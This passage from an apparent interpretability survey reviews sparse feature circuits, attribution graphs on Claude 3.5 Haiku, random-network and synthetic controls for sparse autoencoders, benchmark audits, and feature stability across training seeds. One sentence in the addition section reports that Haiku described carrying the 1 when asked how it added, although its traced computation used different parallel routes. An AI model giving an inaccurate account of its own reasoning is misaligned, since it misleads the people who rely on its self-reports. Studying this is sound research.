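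The DAS result suggests that GPT-2 represents country and continent in separable directions, which a better dictionary could have found. However, the experiment used only 40 cities, and the test swaps involved the same cities as the training swaps, which makes it easier for a supervised method to score well.

### Sparse feature circuits

RAVEL intervenes on one layer at a time. A circuit is a set of units, usually spread over several layers, whose interactions account for some behaviour. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, searched for circuits of SAE latents in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. They studied how the model makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The athlete that the managers like does", where the noun nearest the final verb, "managers", is plural but the subject, "athlete", is singular.

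"Sparse Feature Circuits" trained SAEs on the output of every attention and MLP block and on the residual stream at every layer. The units of its circuits are the SAEs' features and their errors, which are whatever the SAEs fail to reconstruct. The paper compared pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. It estimated each unit's effect from the slope of the model's output with respect to that unit, measured at ten points between the unit's values on the two sentences, and kept the units with the largest effects.

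To test a circuit $C$, they fixed every unit outside it at its average value and measured how strongly the model still preferred the correct verb. If $m(C)$ is that preference, $m(M)$ the preference of the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ the preference with every unit fixed, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

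where $M \setminus C$ is the model with the circuit fixed and everything else running. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. (A lower completeness is better, despite the name.) Suppose the preference is 4 in the full model, 0.5 with everything fixed, 3.3 with only the circuit running and 1.2 with only the rest running. The faithfulness is 2.8/3.5 = 0.8 and the completeness is 0.7/3.5 = 0.2. The second number is needed because a model may have two separate routes to the same answer. Either route alone would then look faithful, and only the completeness would show that the model can manage without it.

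Fewer than 100 latents and error terms explained most of the model's performance on the agreement task, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. But these "neurons" were coordinates of a block's output or of the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits of neurons from inside the MLP blocks are far smaller than circuits of these coordinates.

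The circuits also depended on error terms that nobody could interpret, since removing those in the residual stream badly disrupted the model. Marks and colleagues labelled by hand an 86-unit circuit for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause. Some latents detect the number of the main subject and promote matching verbs. Others detect where the clause begins and help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. This circuit's faithfulness was 0.21, meaning it accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour.

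A second experiment provides stronger evidence for latents over probes. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise people's professions from data in which gender predicted the profession perfectly, so the labels gave a probe no basis for learning one rather than the other. On balanced data, the classifier identified the profession only 61.9% of the time. A person then read the descriptions of the latents in its circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to the profession. Accuracy rose to 88.5%, and to 93.1% after retraining, level with the study's upper bound of 93.0%. Removing neurons instead gave 75.5% at best.

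### How to build an attribution graph

SAE circuits don't explain what happens inside the MLP blocks, so *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which map how a model gets from a particular prompt to its next token. The companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

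The researchers begin by replacing the MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ holds the strengths of the latents at layer $\ell'$, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the MLP block at layer $\ell$. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million latents, of which 235 were active on an average token. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. (The test left out prompts that the original model found easy or got wrong.)

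The replacement isn't accurate enough to explain a particular answer, so for each prompt the researchers add error terms that make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one. They also freeze attention, by copying from the original run how much each token draws on each earlier one, and treat the model's scaling factors as constants. These changes guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

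Freezing makes the connections linear. If latent $s$ is active at strength $a_s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of all the direct paths from it to latent $t$, the edge between them is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Adding up all the edges into a latent gives its input before the threshold. The graph can have millions of edges, so the next step is to prune it. The researchers drop the minus signs and rescale the edges so that those entering each node sum to 1. The influence of one node on another is then the sum over all paths between them, with the edges along each path multiplied together:

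$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose the output gets 60% of its input from latent $P$ and 40% from an error term, and $P$ gets 75% from a word in the prompt and 25% from another error term. The word's influence on the output is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, and the errors account for the other 0.55. In one real graph from the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence traced back to the prompt, compared with 37% when each layer had its own ordinary transcoder. The researchers usually keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence, which cuts the number of nodes about tenfold. They then label the remaining latents and group similar ones by hand.

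The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and the last step is to test it there. Researchers suppress or activate a group of latents, then measure the effect on later latents and on the output. If the graph has a direct edge from one latent to another, weakening the first will almost certainly weaken the second, because the graph and the test use the same frozen weights. A more informative test is whether effects carry through several steps. Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in what the model writes.

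### A state capital

When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answers "Austin". In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which combine with latents for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas ones, had little effect on those for naming a capital, and made Haiku answer with other state capitals. The researchers then suppressed the Texas latents and activated California ones, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento". Swapping in places that aren't US states sometimes required activating the new latents much more strongly.

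Earlier work had already found evidence that language models sometimes, but not always, recall facts in two steps. The Kobe Bryant example had shown a similar chain of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. The graph adds the connections between the steps, as well as the shortcut alongside them. But the intermediate step, the state, was easy to guess, and a researcher with labelled examples could have trained a probe for it.

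### A planned rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before Haiku began the second line. They had expected it to choose the rhyme at the last moment, using latents for the sound and the meaning.

Suppressing the "rabbit" latents at the line break made Haiku write a different line, ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, activating latents for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the new line end with the chosen word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the intervention worked only at the line break. The "rabbit" latents also affected words in the middle of the line by promoting comparisons with "like", which shows that Haiku's early guess at the last word influences the words leading up to it.

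Earlier work had found some evidence of planning. Researchers could sometimes use a model's activity on earlier tokens to read and change its future words, and Jenner and colleagues had found that a chess-playing network represents future moves. A probe could also have found the planned rhyme, but only if someone had thought to look for it on the line break. Because the researchers who found it had expected something else, this case is better evidence for open-ended search than the state capital case. They found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed the others or because Haiku doesn't always plan.

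### Parallel routes in addition

For 36 + 59, one route in the graph estimates the size of the answer and another computes its last digit. On the second route, a latent responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. The two routes combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku gave the usual school method of carrying the 1 rather than these two routes.

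There is a simple reason why the model needs intermediate steps. Before its threshold, a latent's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

A latent that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no latent can detect a sum of 5 in one step from the two numbers alone.

Suppressing the latents for a last digit of 6 in the first number disrupted the last-digit route and left the size estimate mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. This explanation doesn't fit every result, since suppressing the 9 in the second number gave 91 instead of the 92 it predicts.

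Studies of neurons had already found much of this. Nikankin and colleagues had described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics" carried out by neurons that respond to particular ranges and remainders. The graphs add the steps that connect these rules. They also led to the surprising finding that the latent for 6 + 9 is reused in academic references. One journal began in 1960, so the year of its volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. Replacing this latent with the one for 9 + 9 changed Haiku's prediction from 1995 to 1998.

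### Circuits shared between languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The graphs for the three prompts had a similar structure, with shared latents for smallness and for opposites, and separate ones for the language of the answer. Of the 27 latents in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, although only 10 were important enough to remain in all three graphs after pruning.

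Each part could be changed separately. Latents for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, made Haiku give a synonym in the question's language, but only at about four times their normal strength. Replacing the latents for "small" with those for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot" in each language, and swapping the language latents changed the language of the answer.

Researchers already knew that models share neurons and representations between languages, but they disagreed about whether models work in English internally. The graphs support a position in between, in which the middle of the computation is shared across languages but connects more directly to English words than to words in other languages.

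### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from those successes, and even these cover only a small part of what the model does.

Error terms are one cause of failure. They have no inputs, so a trace can't continue past them. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of Haiku refusing a request, written in scrambled letters, for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

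Freezing attention hides other mechanisms. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt" again, Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from earlier in the text, but not why the model attended to that name. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a latent marking the correct option, but leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct. Even the circuit for opposites is incomplete, because the link from "opposite" to "large" works partly by changing attention.

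The graphs also leave out inactive latents, which can be part of the explanation for an output. Haiku has latents that represent being unable to answer, and familiar names suppress them. An explanation of why Haiku answers a question about a famous person therefore has to include the latents that the name suppressed. The researchers found these by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

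Predictions from the graphs are fairly accurate over short distances. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first latent. In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues applied the same perturbations to the replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers.

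A successful intervention also doesn't prove that a latent is one of the model's own units. Many of these experiments needed latent values well outside the normal range, and the researchers often changed several latents at once and chose the layers where the effect was largest. Suppose a latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the direction the model uses. Pushing the latent to ten times its normal strength still moves the activations along the model's direction by three times the normal amount, which could easily change the answer. RAVEL swaps in values from real inputs instead of exaggerated ones, which may partly explain why dictionaries do worse on it.

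Direct evidence also points to a mismatch. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders divided the contexts among latents even more finely. In another example, latents for Copenhagen and Denmark in ordinary transcoders reinforced one another over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the repeated Copenhagen steps into latents at the first layer. That makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model contains the longer process, the graph misrepresents it.

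### Replications on open models

Outside researchers can't run these experiments on Haiku, because its weights aren't public. In May 2025 Anthropic released a library, developed by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, for tracing circuits in open-weight models, and let people explore the graphs on Neuronpedia. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since published joint replications and extensions there.

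The state-capital result also holds in Llama 3.1 8B. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons in that model that link a city to its state, and steering them changed the model's answer. This makes the two-step mechanism more credible, although they did not use a sparse dictionary to find it.

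## Synthetic data and random baselines as controls

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so no test on a real model can show directly how many of them a dictionary has found. Instead, researchers can make activation vectors out of features they chose, train an SAE on the vectors and count how many of the features it recovers. They can also apply a method where there is nothing to find, for example to a network with random weights, and check whether it still produces apparent findings.

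In 2009, neuroscience researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Spots in the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis tested many spots without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers should run a similar check by comparing their findings with a null model, a version of the system that lacks whatever they claim to have found. In the paper's example, a probe trained on the activations of a copy of BERT with random weights could still predict, better than chance, whether a film review was positive, so probes need this control as much as SAEs do.

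The comparison can be a formal test. If a method scores $s$ on the trained network and $s_1, \dots, s_B$ on $B$ randomised copies, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : s_b \ge s\}}{B + 1}$$

With 19 copies, none of which scores as high as the trained network, $p$ is 0.05.

### 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activation vectors from 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions:

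$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. On average, 20 features are active at once. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the average number active. The four SAE types were TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of vectors instead of a fixed number for each vector. Matryoshka also trains small subsets of the dictionary to reconstruct the vectors on their own.

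When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit on every vector allows fewer alternative solutions.

They then made the frequencies uneven, as they are in real text. The most common features were active on about 6% of vectors and the rarest on about three in a million. All four types now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

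The training loss explains this preference. If a feature is active with probability $p_i$, leaving it out of the dictionary adds roughly

$$p_i\, \mathbb{E}[c_i^2]$$

to the average squared error. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all the activity, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE therefore has almost nothing to gain from the rest. It can even have a better use for the spare latents. Two of the most common features coincide on about 0.4% of vectors, over a thousand times as often as the rarest feature appears. One latent for the pair frees a place among the 20 active latents, which can reduce the error more than a latent for the rare feature would.

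Because SAE training penalizes the square of the reconstruction error, a feature's strength matters even more than its frequency. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, studied a model's last step, which stretches some directions more than others. If one direction is stretched 100 times as much as another, an error along it counts 10,000 times as much as an equal error along the other. In one artificial dataset, undoing the stretch before training raised the average similarity between learned and true features from 0.50 to 0.84. In another, whose features already suited the stretched space, the same correction lowered the average from 0.84 to 0.48. So an SAE's features depend on the scale of its input, and nobody knows which scale is right for a real model.

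The test with 100 dimensions is harsher than most real cases. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, interference is typically $\sqrt{20/100}$, or 0.45, against a signal of 1. With 160 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, it would be about 0.26. TopK succeeded with equal frequencies, so recovery was possible, but the other types might do better with more dimensions.

*SynthSAEBench* provides a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two-thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The recommended SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs trained on real language models are presumably also too small to represent every feature. This makes some mixing of features hard to avoid. None of the SAEs recovered the features perfectly. The features are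 directions by construction, so these failures cannot be due to the linear representation hypothesis being false.

In the same benchmark, reconstruction was an actively misleading guide to feature recovery for Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. They had the best explained variance of the five types tested but recovered features poorly. Squeezing the same features into fewer dimensions raised these SAEs' explained variance and lowered their recovery. A more flexible search can apparently use accidental overlaps between features to improve the reconstruction.

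Even on synthetic data, the ranking of SAE types depends on how researchers train them. Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best in the benchmark creators' runs. When Korznikov and colleagues ran the benchmark with the settings from their own experiment, TopK came first and Matryoshka last of four. TopK's advantage also did not carry over to a real model, where TopK SAEs with random parts again scored close to the trained version.

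### Dictionaries with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which some parts had to stay at, or near, their random starting values. If SAE training finds the model's own features, these crippled versions should do much worse. There were three:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions stay random, and training adjusts only the encoder.
- **Nearly frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at or above 0.8.
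- **Frozen encoder:** the directions the encoder compares with each activation vector stay random. Training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Interpretation is accuracy on the detection test, probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent, and editing is the RAVEL score.

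| Dictionary | Explained variance | Interpretation | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Nearly frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.88 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | not given | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | about 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The study's abstract compares the baselines with trained sparse autoencoders, giving scores of 0.87 and 0.90 for interpretation, 0.69 and 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 for editing. (The body of the study has 0.88 instead of 0.87.) The nearly frozen decoder produced the baseline scores for interpretation and editing, and the frozen decoder produced the one for probing. No single baseline came that close on all three tests.

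"Nearly frozen" also leaves more freedom than it seems to. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. If $r$ is its random start and $u$ is a feature's direction at right angles to $r$, the latent can move to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

which has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With 73,728 random starts to choose from, the nearest one to a given feature would have a similarity of about 0.1 and could reach nearly 0.7.

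A latent could match a feature exactly only if its random starting direction had a similarity of at least 0.8 with that feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of even one latent starting that close is below one in $10^{315}$. That rules out an exact match, but a similarity of 0.6 or 0.7 could still be enough to change the model's answers. The fully frozen decoder, whose directions can't turn, scored only 0.554 on editing, where an intervention that does nothing would score about 0.5.

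A stricter limit weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. If a latent must keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to its starting direction, its similarity to a feature at right angles to that direction can reach only about 0.3. Training under this limit still gave an editing score of 0.681 and a probing score of 0.637.

The interpretation and probing scores are simpler to explain because both depend on when a latent is active. The encoder determines this, and in the two decoder baselines the encoder is still trained. The frozen encoder is therefore the better control for these scores, and it did noticeably worse than the trained SAE. It still produced some latents with sensible descriptions, because among tens of thousands of random directions, a few will match a recognisable group of texts by chance.

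Across three layers in two models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, so the abstract's claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is not quite right. At a later layer of Gemma 2 2B, the baseline with a nearly frozen decoder scored 0.509 on editing and the trained SAE scored 0.512, but this is little evidence that they edit equally well, because both scores were barely better than that of an intervention with no effect.

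Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, and the evidence supports that interpretation. All their baselines read activations from a trained model, so if a latent with a nearly random direction responds to expressions of kindness, the model may well represent kindness. But the latent's good score can't show that its direction is the one the model uses.

### An audit of the standard benchmark

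Several of these scores come from SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six of its measures of overall quality. The six include interpretation scores, RAVEL, and two versions of probing with a few latents. The original version uses 5 datasets, and the newer one, sae-probes, uses the 113 collected by Kantamneni and colleagues.

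The remaining two measures come from the work of Marks and colleagues on removing irrelevant latents. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) is based on their experiment with professions and gender, and measures how much removing the latents most related to gender reduces a classifier's bias. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate probe for each of several classes, such as professions. It finds the latents whose removal most damages one probe, and measures how much less their removal damages the others.

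Chanin first ran every test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. From the standard deviation $s$ of the five scores, he worked out how far apart two single runs must be before the difference is more than noise:

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
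| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Original probing test, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The trained SAE and the frozen-decoder baseline differed by 0.029 in probing, less than the 0.035 needed to tell two single runs apart. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs and still found no significant difference, but a test this noisy can't show that the two dictionaries are equally good. The version of the test with 113 datasets could detect a much smaller gap.

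As a second check, Chanin trained four quite different SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them at 28 points during training. A sensible measure of quality should rise as training continues, but SCR and TPP both fell when the test removed 500 latents. SCR also fell for two of the four SAEs at its standard setting of 10, so choosing a dictionary by that score would have favored a less trained one.

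The scores were also poor at separating similar SAEs. Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAE variants three times each. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants: four measures of reconstruction, two of the sae-probes scores and RAVEL. On several of the others, a different variant scored best in each round of training. A researcher who trained each variant only once could easily have published a chance difference as an improvement.

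Finally, he trained 35 SAEs on data from SynthSAEBench, which he helped create, and compared their test scores with how closely their directions matched the true features. For the original probing test, the rank correlation was between 0.55 and 0.82 on a mixed set of tasks, depending on how many latents the classifier could use. For TPP at its standard setting, it was −0.03. For SCR, it was 0.65 with 10 latents removed but −0.64 with 500 removed, so better dictionaries tended to get lower scores in the second case.

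Chanin also tested a perfect dictionary, made from the true feature directions and their exact activations. Even at the standard setting, it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. He recommends dropping both SCR and TPP. Interpretation scores and RAVEL need real text or a real language model, so he couldn't check them against known features.

Probing can rank dictionaries well and still produce high scores for mediocre ones. On tasks with a single true feature, almost every trained SAE exceeded 0.99 accuracy when the classifier could use 16 latents, although the average similarity between the SAEs' directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. This may be why frozen dictionaries can score so close to trained ones on a test that tracks quality.

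### Transformers with random weights

Heap and colleagues randomised the model instead of the dictionary. They trained ordinary SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each model:

- the normal trained model
- the model before any training
- a model with random weights of the same average size and spread as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained model's original token vectors
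- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's vector every time the token appears

They described and scored 100 latents from each SAE. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped across layers. Only the version with fresh noise scored near chance, even though it used the trained weights.

This contrast suggests that the readable latents come from each word having the same input vector every time it occurs. In a random transformer, the word "nature" still has a fixed input vector, and the random layers transform it in the same way each time, apart from what they mix in from earlier tokens. Its occurrences therefore stay fairly close together, so an SAE can give them a latent. A language model can then easily predict when that latent will be active from the description "the word 'nature'". With fresh noise, the occurrences have nothing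 in common from the start.

Random layers also preserve sparse structure more generally. Suppose the input is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. After multiplication by a random matrix $W$, it is

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of $z$ are still active, so a sparse dictionary suits the result as well as it did the input. The nonlinear function in an MLP block complicates this. In small experiments, though, Heap and colleagues found that random MLPs seemed to make data sparser, even when the data was Gaussian noise. They don't know whether structure in the text or this effect of random layers matters more.

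To tell the two kinds of latent apart, they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. If $\pi_v$ is token $v$'s share of the latent's total activity, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v \pi_v \ln \pi_v$$

A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to 20 tokens has an entropy of about 3. Average entropy rose with depth in the trained models, but in the random ones it was generally lower and did not rise. Entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction, since a latent that responds to arbitrary tokens would also have a high value, but it showed a difference between the trained and random models that the description scores did not show.

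Other researchers replied that this was less damaging than it looked. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online forum discussion, one commenter argued that the scores are similar because single-token latents are the easiest kind to describe. The thread also quotes a control that Bricken and colleagues ran in 2023. Their SAE for a one-layer model with random weights had many single-token latents, for words such as "file" and "nature". Its other latents responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't make sense of them. They concluded that training gives a model's activations more structure than the text alone does.

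The two studies are compatible. Description scores were lower for random weights than for trained weights in that one-layer model, and Heap and colleagues found the same in the smallest Pythia models, though the gap narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average description score can't show that SAEs find something extra in trained transformers, not that SAEs find nothing extra.

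### Controls that separate the trained from the random

Some later tests do distinguish normal models from ones with random weights. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a normal GPT-2 and on one with random weights. Latents from the random model could again get high description scores. But when they retrained the SAEs from new random starts, a large share of the latents from the normal model reappeared, while most of those from the random model did not.

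Untrained models can also serve as a control for methods that don't use an SAE. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for features directly in the coordinates of a model's activations, and it repeats the search on three untrained models. None of 175 features passed the discovery threshold in two of these models, and 11 passed in the third. The paper attributes the remaining better-than-chance scores to similarities between token vectors that persist through the random layers, which is close to the cause Heap and colleagues suspect.

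*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points to two more tests with clear results. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on networks that play chess, where a program can check the state of the board. The SAEs captured far more of that state when the network was trained than when its weights were random. Heap and colleagues suggest that games differ from language because rare ideas in language often have their own rare words, while useful ideas in chess need not be rare.

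The survey's other example is a well-studied task in which GPT-2 has to work out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. Makelov and colleagues tried to control the model's answer by changing a few latents, and a dictionary with frozen random directions did markedly worse than trained ones. Because the task has a known circuit, researchers can check whether a few latents control the right parts of the computation. This is a more demanding test than picking the best latent out of tens of thousands.

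Two studies from October 2026 ran a random dictionary against their own results and came to opposite conclusions. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses latents to match equivalent terms across languages and databases. Its researchers added a random encoder with the same 131,072 latents and a similar L0, and wrote down beforehand how large the SAE's lead had to be for their title to stand. The SAE led clearly on the biomedical tasks, and the random version did worse than the original activations on every task. (The match was imperfect, since 11% of the random latents were never active in a sample used to set the threshold.)

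*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) detects changes that fine-tuning makes to a model by comparing networks of related latents. Detection worked just as well when random directions replaced the SAE's. The paper therefore withdraws any claim that the signature is about SAE features, and notes that the random version takes less compute. The method still needs the SAE to name what changed, and the random control can't show whether those names are right.

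Another control is to test each feature on text written to fit a different feature's name. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which applies SAEs to documents about clinical trials, used a language model to write passages to fit each feature's name. Neurons and random directions looked as good as SAE latents when scored by the share of these passages that strongly activated the named feature. But when each feature was tested on passages written for another feature's name, neurons and random directions were strongly active on 36–66% of them, and SAE latents on 2–4%. The neurons had scored well because they responded to many passages whether or not they matched the neurons' names. Without this control, the comparison would have hidden a real advantage of SAE latents over neurons.

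### Claims that a passing score can support

High explained variance shows that a few latents can summarise most of the variation in the activations, but not that those latents are the model's features. In synthetic tests, SAEs reconstructed the activations well while missing more than 90% of the known features.

A high interpretation score supports the claim that a latent is active on a recognisable kind of text. To claim that the model learned to represent that kind of text, researchers also need to show that a random network wouldn't yield a similar latent. Some of the best-known findings meet this standard without an explicit comparison. For example, one latent activates on the Golden Gate Bridge's names in English, Korean and Greek, and also on pictures of the bridge. There is no reason to expect this from random weights, especially the response to pictures. A latent for a single word,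 such as "nature", does need to be compared explicitly with latents from a random network.

Interventions call for similar caution. If editing a latent changes the intended answer and leaves the others alone, the edit can be used to control the model. But the same is possible with a nearly frozen dictionary, whose directions stay close to their random starting values, so the result doesn't show that training found the model's own directions. To show that, the trained dictionary must outperform a random one of the same size and sparsity by clearly more than the noise in the measurement.

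Even a clear lead over a control rules out only the alternative that the control represents. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several other controls, including networks with one randomised block and networks saved partway through training, and calls passing such tests a low bar. Two explanations can both beat a random-network baseline and still contradict each other.

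## Repeated training and geometry: are the features stable units?

A random control can show that training found something in a model, but not that a second training run would find the same thing. Two dictionaries trained on the same activations can contain quite different latents, and a larger dictionary can rearrange a smaller one's latents instead of only adding to them. Neither should happen if latents are parts of the model. One reason for these differences is that SAE training rewards a dictionary for merging features that the model keeps apart. Another may be that some features aren't single directions, so there are many equally good ways to divide them into latents.

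### The same data, different random starts

An SAE's weights start as random numbers set by a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each on the sixth MLP block of Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, so only the seed differed.

Latents come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to work out which ones in the two SAEs correspond. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two random directions in a space of this size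 typically have a similarity of about 0.04, so hardly any of these matches can be accidents.

By this count, 42% of the latents were shared, compared with 30% for a dictionary of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Adding more runs increased the share of matched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in each still had no match in the other eight.

Longer training raised agreement, while larger dictionaries and more active latents per token lowered it. Agreement was lower for TopK SAEs than for ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. This may be why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller ReLU dictionaries, reported that over 90% of latents were shared.

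Some of the unmatched latents are interpretable. One responds to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description has a detection score of 0.865. The closest latent the algorithm could pair it with had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments of longer words. Latents that recurred in more runs had better descriptions on average, but someone who trains a single SAE will miss some interpretable ones.

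Gerasimov and colleagues asked how much the unstable latents matter. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream and computed, for each latent in one of them, the share of the other 95 that contained a similar direction. The average share was about 0.75, and most latents were close to 0 or 1. The stable latents were active more than twice as often as the unstable ones. Removing a set of stable latents also damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Counting all latents equally therefore exaggerates the disagreement between runs.

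They suggest that many unstable latents are different ways of dividing up the same region of the activation space. Suppose that one run covers six dimensions with six latents at right angles, and that a second run has a latent pointing equally along all six. Its similarity with each of them is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 0.41$$

which is too low to count as a match, although both runs describe the same six dimensions. In support of this, a classifier that learned to recognise one run's unstable latents from their directions did almost as well on another run's. The region in question is large, however. By one measure of dimension, the unstable latents span about 60% of the residual stream's dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones.

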